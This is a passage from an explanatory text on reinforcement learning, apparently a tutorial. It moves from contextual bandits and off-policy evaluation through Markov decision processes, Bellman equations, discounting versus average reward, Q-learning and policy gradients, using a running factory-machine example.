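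and gives the remaining probability to $b$. Here $A$ is the number of actions, and $\gamma$ is an exploration parameter, unrelated to the discount factor. This rule is known as *inverse gap weighting*, because an action's probability falls as its predicted gap grows.

Suppose the predictions for three actions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and $\gamma = 20$. The probabilities are

- 1/(3 + 20 × 0.1) = 0.20 for the second action
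- 1/(3 + 20 × 0.4) = 0.09 for the third action
- 1 − 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.71 for the first action

Epsilon-greedy would explore the second and third actions equally often. A larger $\gamma$ reduces exploration. At $\gamma = 200$, the same predictions give the three actions probabilities of about 0.94, 0.04 and 0.01.

The rule works because the agent keeps trying good actions that the model underrates. If the third action actually averages 0.9, the agent still picks it about once in 11 rounds, and each try gives the regression a large error to correct. An action that the model rates only slightly too low gets more tries, which it needs because small errors take more data to detect.

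With a suitable $\gamma$, regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{A\,T\,E}$, where $E$ bounds how much the regression's total squared error exceeds that of the best model in its class. For a finite list of models, $E$ need only grow with the logarithm of the number of models, so SquareCB avoids the optimistic agent's problem. The guarantee assumes that one of the models is correct, and it weakens gradually if one is only approximately correct. It also requires the regression to predict well on whatever data the agent collects, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network.

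Foster and Rakhlin also found that for some large classes of models, every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ even if the best action is always better than the others by a fixed margin. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary bandits.

### Evaluating a policy from another policy's log

A company with a record of past choices would like to know how a new policy would have done without trying it on customers. It can estimate this if the old policy chose at random and the log includes the probability of each choice. Suppose the log covers $n$ cases, and the old policy picked action $a_i$ with probability $p_i$. The estimated average reward of a new policy $\pi$ is

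$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i.$$

This is *inverse propensity scoring*, the same correction that keeps Exp3's estimates right on average. If a site showed banner B to 10% of 1,000 visitors and 20 of those who saw it clicked, each click counts ten times, so a policy that always shows B has an estimated click rate of 20 × 10/1,000 = 0.2.

Small probabilities make the estimate noisy. If B's true click rate is 0.2, the estimate from 1,000 visitors has a standard error of about 0.044. If the site had shown B to only 1% of visitors, one extra click would move the estimate by 0.1, and the standard error would be about 0.14. If it had never shown B, the log would contain no evidence about B.

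*Doubly robust* estimation, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) introduced to contextual bandits, reduces the noise by starting from a regression model's predictions and using the weighted log only to correct their errors. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the logged probabilities are accurate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) concludes that the method "virtually always improves" on inverse propensity scoring, but how much it helps depends on the problem. With a logging probability of 10%, even perfect predictions of the click rate would lower the standard error only from 0.044 to 0.040 if that rate were 0.2, but from 0.086 to 0.040 if it were 0.8.

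An ordinary A/B test produces a suitable log because it assigns options at random with known probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses such logs to predict whether a contextual bandit would do better than the fixed test. This check is useful before deployment because a new bandit has to explore while it has little data, which can temporarily worsen its results.

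### Deployed systems

The best-known early experiment used Yahoo's front page. In May 2009, Yahoo showed a sample of its visitors articles chosen uniformly at random. Li and colleagues tuned several algorithms on one day of this data and replayed about 36 million visits from a later week. They counted a visit, and let the algorithm learn from it, only when the algorithm picked the article that Yahoo had actually shown. Because Yahoo's choices were random, the visits they kept were a fair sample of those the algorithm would have received if it had run live.

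LinUCB described each visitor by six numbers, most of which measured how closely the visitor resembled five typical groups of readers. Its click rate was 12.5% higher than that of epsilon-greedy without context. It even beat a rule given each article's overall click rate in advance but no information about the visitor. Most of the gain came from the visitor data rather than the confidence bounds, since epsilon-greedy with the same linear model gained 10.8%. The method of exploration mattered more when data was scarce. With only 1% of the data to learn from, a version of LinUCB that shared information between articles gained 20.1%, compared with 8.8% for epsilon-greedy with the same model.

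Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, tested LinUCB live on product pages at the American retailer Target. The algorithm chose and ordered seven panels of recommendations from a set of 18, using 24 numbers describing the product and the visitor. The test ran for almost two weeks on 30% of traffic, half of which saw a fixed order instead. Clicks rose by 4.9% on the website and 2.4% in the app, and order conversion rose by 2.8% and 0.23%, respectively. Because the fixed order was the same for every product category, the test shows the value of adapting the page but provides little evidence about how well LinUCB explores. Rath and colleagues expect richer data about users to bring larger gains, but the gains were smaller in the app, where users are typically logged in and the system has more data about them.

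They ran a live test because they consider it infeasible to compare contextual bandit algorithms from logs. Logs do allow the comparison if the system that produced them made a small share of its choices at random, but plain LinUCB's choices involve no randomness. The system in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses LinUCB to choose among five push messages but makes 10% of its choices uniformly at random. Every message therefore has at least a 2% chance of being sent, and weighting each logged outcome by the inverse of its message's chance never gives a weight above 50.

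In May 2025, the fantasy sports company Dream11 began using a contextual bandit to arrange the contests it offers to all its users, according to *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026). The bandit's reward gave revenue twice the weight of either short-term engagement or long-term retention. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies that have deployed SquareCB or inverse gap weighting.

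### When actions change later contexts

All of these methods assume that an action doesn't affect later contexts. This is reasonable for steel and aluminium orders, but a recommender system may change the tastes it is learning. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that anyone who chooses a recommendation policy also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, how users' preferences will shift. At the time, nobody had measured how often harmful shifts occur in practice.

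A randomised experiment on the social network X provides some evidence that a feed's choices can have lasting effects. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The difference of 3.7 percentage points is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0). Among users who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made almost no difference to whether they followed such accounts. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that users keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. Those accounts affect what users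 see next, so the feed's earlier choices have changed the later contexts.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) analyses a mathematical model in which a linear contextual bandit treats users' tastes as fixed, while its recommendations pull users towards whatever it shows them. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns what users like. But if it explores too little, it can push their tastes apart, so the exploration rate affects users as well as the speed of learning.

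Regret doesn't always measure this kind of harm. Suppose a new visitor clicks on a sensational story with probability 0.6 and on a careful one with probability 0.5, but after seeing one sensational story, she clicks on any later story with probability 0.2. Over ten visits, showing her only careful stories would get 5 clicks on average. A contextual bandit agent that knows all these probabilities shows her the sensational story first and gets an average of 0.6 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.4 clicks. Its regret is zero, because on each visit it chose a story that she was at least as likely to click on as any other at that point.

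## What if today's action changes tomorrow's situation?

The contextual bandit agent got less than half of the clicks it could have had, because its model left out how today's story affects what the visitor does later. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) includes such effects.

### The model

An MDP has five parts, which Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, list in the usual way:

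- the set of states
- the set of actions
- the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$
- the reward function $R(s,a)$, the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$
- the start distribution $\mu_0$, which gives the probability of each state at the first step

The factory machine with a wear gauge makes a small example:

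| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good with probability 0.8, worn with probability 0.2 |
| Good | Repair | −5 | Good |
| Worn | Run | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −5 | Good |

The manager has this table, so the problem is one of planning.

The definition contains the Markov property, because $P$ and $R$ depend only on the current state and action. Whether real data fit this depends on both the machine and how someone describes it. Suppose a repair makes the machine like new. A day's running turns a new machine into a used one with probability 0.4, and a used machine into a worn one with probability 0.4. New and used machines are equally profitable, so the manager records both as "good". The chance that a good machine wears out is then zero on the first day after a repair, 0.16 on the second and about 0.23 on the third. "Good" is therefore not a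 Markov state, because the odds depend on how long ago the repair was. If the manager records new and used separately, the description has the Markov property.

### Values and the Bellman equations

To compare an immediate loss with a later gain, the agent needs a number for how good it is to be in each state. The *value function* of a policy $\pi$ gives the expected return from a state. A second version gives the expected return if the agent first takes some particular action and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

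$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a].$$

These are averages over infinitely many possible futures, but nobody has to list the futures to calculate them. The return is today's reward plus the discounted return from tomorrow, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. By the Markov property, the expected return from tomorrow depends only on tomorrow's state, so it equals $V^\pi(s')$ if that state is $s'$. Averaging over the possible next states gives

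$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

If the policy picks action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$, then $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$, which is the *Bellman equation* for the policy. Each state has one such equation, and all of them are linear, so school algebra is enough to solve a small case.

Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policy of never repairing. A worn machine earns 4 a day for ever, so $V(\text{worn}) = 4 + 0.9\,V(\text{worn})$, which gives 40. For a good machine,

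$$V(\text{good}) = 10 + 0.9\,\big(0.8\,V(\text{good}) + 0.2 \times 40\big),$$

which gives 17.2/0.28 = 61.4.

Suppose the manager repairs the machine whenever it is worn. The equation for the worn state becomes $V(\text{worn}) = -5 + 0.9\,V(\text{good})$. Putting this into the equation for the good state gives $V(\text{good}) = 9.1 + 0.882\,V(\text{good})$, so $V(\text{good}) = 77.1$ and $V(\text{worn}) = 64.4$, both higher than before.

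That doesn't yet show that no third policy is better still. For this, the agent needs the *Bellman optimality equation*, which replaces the policy's action with the best one:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big].$$

Murphy explains that the optimal values are the only solution, and that an agent acts optimally if it picks the maximising action in every state. The values 77.1 for the good state and 64.4 for the worn state are that solution. In the worn state, repairing is worth 64.4 and running is worth 4 + 0.9 × 64.4 = 62.0. In the good state, running is worth 77.1 and repairing is worth 64.4. The manager should therefore repair the machine when it is worn and run it otherwise. Putting off a needed repair by one day lowers the value by about 2.4.

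An agent that looks only one step ahead compares a reward of 4 with a reward of −5 and never repairs. A contextual bandit algorithm with the gauge reading as its context would learn the same policy.

### When a fixed rule is enough

The optimal policy here is a rule that gives one action for each gauge reading. It uses no randomness and no memory, and it never changes. Murphy notes that every finite MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy. Randomness doesn't help, because an agent that chooses at random between actions gets the average of their Q-values, which can't be higher than the largest. Memory doesn't help either, because two histories that end in the same state have the same odds for everything that follows. And if the process has no fixed end, the agent faces the same problem in a given state tomorrow as it would today, so the rule doesn't need to change over time.

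Each of these reasons can fail if the problem changes. With a deadline, the best action may depend on the number of steps left. A constraint can make randomness useful. Suppose the factory may repair the machine on at most one day in ten, on average. A good machine lasts five days on average, so repairing it as soon as it wears out would mean a repair every six days on average, which is too often. The only fixed rule that obeys the limit is never to repair, and it earns 4 a day in the long run. But if the manager repairs a worn machine with probability 0.2 each day, an average cycle has five good days, four days of running worn and one repair. This obeys the limit and earns (50 + 16 − 5)/10 = 6.1 a day. A manager who always repaired on the fifth worn day would earn the same, but would have to keep count of the worn days.

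### Value iteration and policy iteration

Two states and two actions give four deterministic policies, so the manager could evaluate all of them. With 20 states there would be more than a million, but two standard methods find the best policy without trying every one.

*Value iteration* starts from a guess, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand side of the optimality equation. Each pass over all the states is a *sweep*. For the machine, the first few sweeps give

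| Sweep | Good | Worn | Better action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | Run |
| 2 | 17.9 | 7.6 | Run |
| 3 | 24.3 | 11.1 | Repair |
| 4 | 29.5 | 16.8 | Repair |
| Limit | 77.1 | 64.4 | Repair |

After $k$ sweeps, the values are the best discounted totals for a run of $k$ days. The policy is right from the third sweep onwards, although the values are still far too low. Policies often become right before the values do, because choosing an action requires only the differences between values.

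Discounting makes the values converge. Suppose every state's estimate is wrong by at most $d$. In the next sweep, the agent averages these estimates over the possible next states, which can't increase the largest error, and then multiplies by $\gamma$. The score of every action is therefore wrong by at most $\gamma d$, and so is the highest score. Each sweep thus multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, whatever the starting guess. Mathematicians call such an operation a *contraction*. For the machine, this guarantees an error below 1 after 42 sweeps with $\gamma = 0.9$ and after 659 with $\gamma = 0.99$, but it gives no guarantee with $\gamma = 1$.

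The agent also has to know when it can stop refining its value estimates. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, a policy that picks the actions with the best estimated values has a return at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this bound is $18\varepsilon$, so small errors in the estimates can in principle cause a much larger loss of return.

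*Policy iteration* works on complete policies instead. It calculates the exact values of the current policy, switches to the action that looks best in each state by those values, and repeats. Suppose the manager begins by never repairing, with values of 61.4 and 40. Repairing a worn machine once, and then never again, is worth −5 + 0.9 × 61.4 = 50.3. This is more than the 40 from never repairing it, so the manager switches to repairing in the worn state. The values of the new policy are 77.1 and 64.4. No further switch helps, so the method stops after one improvement.

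A switch that helps once also helps if the agent makes it permanent. Under the old plan, the manager would leave the machine worn the next time it wears out. Repairing it again instead is another improvement, and the same argument applies to every later breakdown. Since each round gives a strictly better policy and the number of policies is finite, policy iteration must reach the optimum.

Value iteration is usually credited to Bellman, but Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on games already contained it as a special case. People recognised this only later. Ronald Howard invented policy iteration while working out which customers should get the Sears catalogue, a problem he had been solving with value iteration.

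### Three meanings of "the long run"

The machine's best policy so far depends on $\gamma = 0.9$, a number that isn't based on anything in the factory. Other ways of defining good performance over time sometimes lead to different actions.

If the factory will close after a known number of days, the manager can maximise the plain total of the rewards by planning backwards from the last day. With one day left, a worn machine should run, for a reward of 4. With two days left, running it twice earns 8, while repairing it and then running it earns only 5. With three days left, running it every day earns 12, but a repair followed by two days that start in good condition earns 13.8 on average. So the manager should repair a worn machine only if at least three days remain. Similarly, if the website visitor will make ten visits, the best plan is to show her careful stories on the first nine and the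 sensational one on the last, when there are no later visits for it to harm. This earns an average of 5.1 clicks over the ten visits.

The discounted return suits a run with no fixed end, and its verdict depends on $\gamma$. A repair costs 9 in today's reward, since the factory gets −5 where it could have had 4. In return, the machine earns 6 more on each later day that it stays in good condition. Tomorrow it is certain to be good, and after each day of running it is still good with probability 0.8, so the discounted gain is

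$$6\gamma\,\big(1 + 0.8\gamma + (0.8\gamma)^2 + \cdots\big) = \frac{6\gamma}{1 - 0.8\gamma}.$$

This is more than 9 when $\gamma$ exceeds 9/13.2, or about 0.68. Below that, never repairing really is the optimal policy.

*Average reward* drops the discount and measures the reward per step over an endless run:

$$\rho^\pi = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

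If the manager repairs the machine when it is worn, an average cycle has five good days and one repair day, so the machine earns (50 − 5)/6 = 7.5 a day. Without repairs, the machine eventually wears out and earns 4 a day from then on.

Planning for average reward requires a different kind of value. Totals over an endless run are infinite, but the difference between two starting states is usually finite. Starting with a good machine rather than a worn one is worth 12.5 in total under the repair policy. If $h(s)$ is the head start that state $s$ gives, or its *bias*, the optimality equation becomes

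$$\rho + h(s) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big].$$

Setting $h(\text{worn}) = 0$ and $h(\text{good}) = 12.5$ solves it with $\rho = 7.5$. In the worn state, repairing scores −5 + 12.5 = 7.5 and running scores 4.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted return tends to the average reward. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) cites this classical result, which is due to the statistician David Blackwell. For the repair policy, the scaled return is 7.7 from the good state and 6.4 from the worn state when $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the two values are 7.52 and 7.40, so the starting state hardly matters.

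### Does the discount belong to the goal?

Sometimes there are real reasons to discount future rewards. Money next year is worth less than money now, and a machine may be scrapped any day. But these reasons also determine the size of the discount, and the resulting values are very different from those people normally use. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the right discount factor for one day is about 0.99987. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per day, a profit that arrives in a month counts for about 4% of its value, far less than it would be worth to a factory owner.

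Most applications use a discount for convenience, because it keeps endless sums finite and makes value iteration converge. *EVAL* (2025), which presents a method for learning with average rewards, describes discounting as often just a useful proxy for the total reward of an episode. It suggests that average reward has been unpopular perhaps because it lacked successful algorithms. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls the discounted objective "a crutch" for long-term average performance. In its motivating example, a standard deep learning algorithm can solve the task after careful tuning of the discount factor $\gamma$, but the result is quite sensitive to the choice.

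A discount also gives the agent a reason to reach a goal sooner. But the designer could get the same effect by giving a negative reward for each step, which would at least make the penalty for delay explicit.

If the discount is only a tool, it should not change which policy is best. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP has a threshold below 1, the *Blackwell discount factor*, above which any policy that is optimal for the discounted return is also optimal for the average. This threshold is about 0.68 for the machine, but in general it can lie anywhere below 1. If a repair cost 25 instead of 5, repairing would still earn slightly more per day than never repairing (4.17 against 4), but it would be optimal for the discounted return only if $\gamma$ exceeded 0.993, so an agent using the popular value of 0.99 would let the machine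 decay.

In this case the mistake reduces the average reward by only 4%, but the loss can be much larger. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has an example with two loops in which a discounting agent picks the wrong one whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.80. A choice between a reward of 5 every five steps and 20 every ten steps has the same threshold, and the wrong choice earns half as much per step. Setting $\gamma$ very close to 1 would avoid most such mistakes but require many more sweeps. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) also points out that nobody knows how close is close enough without first solving the problem.

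The title of that paper refers to a more radical objection, which concerns agents that can't choose an action separately for every state. With a table of states, one policy is best from all of them at once, so "maximise the discounted return" has a clear meaning. A neural network with limited capacity may have to accept a worse result from some states to get a better one from others. Someone then has to say how much each state counts. In a process that never ends, the natural weight is the share of time that the policy spends in each state. But with these weights, the discount cancels out. The repair policy spends 5/6 of its time in the good state and 1/6 in the worn state, and

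$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 77.1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 64.4 = 75 = \frac{7.5}{1-0.9}.$$

The weighted value equals the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so it ranks policies in the same order as the average reward does, whatever the discount factor. But common learning algorithms find different policies for different discount factors, which means they are not maximising the weighted value.

The objection is right about processes that never end, but the title overstates it. If the designer weights the states by the start distribution instead, the discounted return is a well-defined objective. It mainly measures how well the agent does near the beginning, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ the first 22 steps carry 90% of the weight. That is sensible for a short game that the agent plays repeatedly from the start. For a factory that will run for years, it's hard to see why the first three weeks should count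 for nearly everything. The more moderate position in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) seems about right: discounting is problematic in environments that have no discount of their own.

### When the average misbehaves

Average reward also has defects. It is unaffected by anything that happens over a finite period. A manager who repairs the machine sensibly from now on has the same average, 7.5, as one who first wastes a thousand days. To separate them, we have to compare their biases as well, or require a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 (*Blackwell optimality*). Dewanto and Gallagher consider it an advantage that average-reward methods can be extended to finer criteria like these without bringing back a discount.

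The limit of the average reward may not exist. If a policy collects a reward of 1 for one day, nothing for two days, 1 a day for the next four, nothing for eight, and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite MDP, this can happen only with policies that change over time, because a fixed policy always has a well-defined average from each starting state.

However, that average can depend on where the agent starts, which is a more serious problem in practice. Suppose that running a worn machine could break it beyond repair. The best possible average would then be zero, whereas from the good state it might be 7. An agent learning by trial and error can't be guaranteed to approach the best average, since it may destroy the machine before it finds out that this is possible. Researchers usually assume that such traps don't exist. Zamir and colleagues define an MDP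 as *communicating* if the agent can get from any state to any other, and its *diameter* as the longest expected time that any such trip takes under the fastest policy for that trip. The factory machine has a diameter of five days, which is how long a good machine takes to wear out. The best average is also the same from every starting state under a weaker condition, which allows some states that the agent is bound to leave for good.

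The discounted return needs no such condition. It gives every state of the breakable machine a finite value and a best action, which is probably the best practical argument for using it.

### The cost of planning with a known model

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, one sweep of value iteration takes about $S^2A$ multiplications, because it averages over every possible next state for each action in each state. For 1,000 states and 10 actions this is ten million, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. If each action can lead to only a few states, a sweep takes far fewer. The number of sweeps grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

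Policy iteration typically needs few rounds, but each one requires solving $S$ linear equations, which takes on the order of $S^3$ steps with the textbook method. In theory, solving linear equations is about as hard as multiplying two matrices. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released a computer-checked proof in October 2026 that the multiplication takes only about $S^{2.25}$ steps. Earlier methods with low exponents were faster only for matrices too large to be of any use, so there may be no practical gain.

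A third approach is *linear programming*, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. For the machine, the optimal values are the smallest numbers that satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
V(\text{good}) &\ge 10 + 0.9\,\big(0.8\,V(\text{good}) + 0.2\,V(\text{worn})\big), & V(\text{good}) &\ge -5 + 0.9\,V(\text{good}),\\
V(\text{worn}) &\ge 4 + 0.9\,V(\text{worn}), & V(\text{worn}) &\ge -5 + 0.9\,V(\text{good}).
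\end{aligned}$$

There is one inequality for each state and action, and any method that minimises $V(\text{good}) + V(\text{worn})$ under these conditions finds 77.1 and 64.4.

This form matters mostly for theory. Mathematicians have known since the ellipsoid method that linear programming takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this guarantee was weak, because the number of arithmetic operations could also grow with the number of digits in the data. A *strongly polynomial* method limits the number of operations based only on the number of variables and inequalities.

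Yinyu Ye proved that policy iteration and a version of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, are both strongly polynomial for MDPs with a fixed discount factor $\gamma$. His bound on their running time grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, removed the dependence on $\gamma$ for problems in which actions have no random effects. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming, which covers random MDPs with any discount factor. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a related result from the same time, a polynomial-time algorithm for the game version, where an opponent chooses the actions in some states.

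*Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) reduces exact planning to two easier tasks: evaluating given policies and finding approximately optimal values. Any improvement in approximate planning can therefore speed up exact planning.

### Too many states

All these guarantees are polynomial in the number of states, but that number is often the main obstacle. Suppose the factory has 20 machines and one mechanic, who can repair one machine a day. A state now consists of the condition of every machine, worn or not, so there are $2^{20}$ states, or about a million. With 40 machines there are about a trillion, and storing one value for each would take nearly nine terabytes. If the gauges had ten levels instead of two, even 20 machines would have $10^{20}$ states. Each new variable adds only one line to the description of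 the problem but multiplies the number of states. Bellman called this the *curse of dimensionality*.

Sometimes a large problem can be split into smaller ones. If every machine had its own mechanic, the manager could solve 20 separate problems with two states each. This doesn't work with a shared mechanic, because repairing one machine today means leaving the others as they are.

A planner may also be able to ignore most states. *Real-time dynamic programming*, which Murphy describes, updates values only for states the agent reaches. This works well for finding a route from one place to another, since the agent never visits most of the map.

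Another method uses simulation instead of a stored table. Before each decision, the planner simulates a few possible outcomes of every action, then a few outcomes of every action after those, and so on. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states, but it multiplies with every step of lookahead. With only two actions and ten simulated outcomes for each, looking ten days ahead takes about $20^{10}$, or ten trillion, simulated days.

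## How can an agent learn when it does not know the rules?

Value iteration and policy iteration start from a table of probabilities and rewards. A manager who has just bought the machine does not have this table. She can only run the machine, repair it, watch the gauge and count the money.

This is harder than a bandit problem for two reasons. First, the agent must work out which earlier action earned a late reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. Second, some discoveries take a series of coordinated actions. To find out how a machine performs after ten days without a repair, the factory has to leave it unrepaired for ten days in a row, so trying an unusual action now and then isn't enough.

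### Estimating a model

The most direct approach is to build the missing table from experience. A model-based agent does this by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}.$$

The agent estimates rewards by their averages, then plans as if the estimates were true. Suppose the manager has run a good machine on 50 days and it wore out on 12 of them. She estimates the daily chance of wear as 0.24, while the true chance is 0.2. Her policy will still be right, because with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the other numbers as before, repairing a worn machine is best whenever this chance is below about 0.56.

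Planning also handles credit assignment. If the manager has seen that a repair makes a worn machine good, and knows from other days what good machines earn, the Bellman equation combines the two facts to give the value of the repair.

Learning a model has drawbacks in larger problems. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full transition table has ten million entries, whereas a table of Q-values has ten thousand. Errors also build up over long simulations. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it predicts all 100 steps of a run correctly only about 37% of the time. One compromise is Sutton's *Dyna*, in which the agent learns from each real step and then from several short simulations.

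### Temporal-difference learning

An agent can also learn values without a model. It could follow a policy, record the return it gets from each state and average the returns for each state. But it would have to wait until the end of each run to update its estimates, and every return would include the random effects of every later step.

*Temporal-difference learning* updates the estimate after every step. In place of the rewards still to come, it uses the agent's current estimate for the next state:

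$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big].$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. The part in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. Using one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*.

Suppose the manager's estimates are 50 for a good machine and 40 for a worn one. A good machine earns 10 today but becomes worn. The new evidence is 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate for the good state falls from 50 to 49.6. It falls even though today's profit was normal, because the new evidence includes the lower profits expected from a worn machine.

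### Q-learning

Temporal-difference learning in this form evaluates a policy that someone has already chosen. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, finds the best policy by estimating the value of each action in each state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation with one observed next state in place of the average over all possible next states. Suppose the machine is worn and the manager's estimate for repairing it is 0. She repairs it, which gives a reward of −5, and the machine is good the next morning. If her best estimate for a good machine is 50, the target is −5 + 0.9 × 50 = 40. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0 to 0 + 0.1 × (40 − 0) = 4, even though the repair lost money that day. If the target stayed at 40, the estimate would be 90% of the way there after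 22 updates. But the target also rises as the manager learns that a good machine is worth 77.1, and the estimate for the repair approaches its true value of 64.4.

The update uses the best next action even if the agent then does something else. Q-learning is therefore *off-policy*, meaning the agent can learn about one policy while following another. An *on-policy* method learns the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its exploratory mistakes. Singh et al. point out that off-policy methods can, in principle, separate exploration from control. For example, the manager could try odd repair schedules for a month and still be learning the value of the best one.

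With a table of estimates, Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if

- the agent keeps trying every action in every state, without ever stopping for good
- the step sizes for each pair add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum
- rewards have bounded size and $\gamma$ is below 1

The step sizes must stay large enough to correct any starting error but shrink enough for the noise to average out. A step size of $1/n$ for the $n$th update of a pair meets both requirements. A constant step size of 0.1 never shrinks, so if outcomes are random, the estimates keep fluctuating around the right values.

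Convergence in this sense can be extremely slow. A worn machine that earns 4 every day and is never repaired has a true value of 40, with no randomness. If the estimate starts at 0 and the step size is $1/n$, update $n$ multiplies the error by $1 - 0.1/n$. After a thousand updates the estimate is still about 19 too low, and after a million it is 9 too low. A constant step size of 0.1 removes nearly all of the error within a thousand updates. Schedules that shrink more slowly, such as $1/n^{0.6}$, also meet the conditions and reduce the error much faster than $1/n$ here.

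### Why approximation can make values diverge

When there are too many states to store in a table, the agent has to use *function approximation*, such as a neural network that estimates values for states it has never visited. The convergence proof then no longer applies, and the estimates can grow without limit.

A problem with two states and one weight, $w$, is enough to show this. The agent estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. The first state always leads to the second, after which the run ends. Every reward is zero, so $w = 0$ gives both values exactly. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and suppose $w$ starts at 1.

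- In an update from the first state, the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate is 1, so $w$ rises to 1.08.
- In an update from the second state, the target is 0 and the estimate is 2. The estimate changes twice as fast as $w$, which doubles the step, so $w$ falls to 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.6.

An agent that learns from its own complete runs makes both updates equally often, and $w$ shrinks by about 35% per run. But if it learns from someone else's log with seven or more records of the first state for each record of the second, $w$ grows without limit, because each time the agent raises $w$ to bring the first estimate closer to its target, it raises the target by more. With records of the first state only, $w$ reaches 2,200 times its starting value after 100 updates.

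This requires bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation together, a combination researchers call the *deadly triad*. If the agent had separate estimates for the two states, correcting one would not change the other. If it used complete returns, the target would always be zero.

The combination doesn't always cause divergence. Meyn proved that the weights of Q-learning with a linear model eventually stay within bounds if the agent favours actions with higher estimates, keeps some random choice, and adjusts how strongly it favours those actions as the weights change. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) builds on this proof and shows how fast the weights reach a bounded region. Bounded weights can still give wrong values, so the result doesn't guarantee a good policy.

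DQN, the program that made deep Q-learning famous by learning to play Atari video games, uses two remedies. It learns from random samples of stored past steps, and it computes the targets with an older copy of the network so that they don't change with every update.

### Policy gradients

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, without needing to estimate which action is best. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a network, and gives a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for each action. The agent runs an episode and then makes the actions it took more probable if the results were good, and less probable if they were bad. In the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, the average direction of change is

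$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward of an episode and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The *baseline* $b(s_t)$ is a number that doesn't depend on the action, usually an estimate of the average return from that state.

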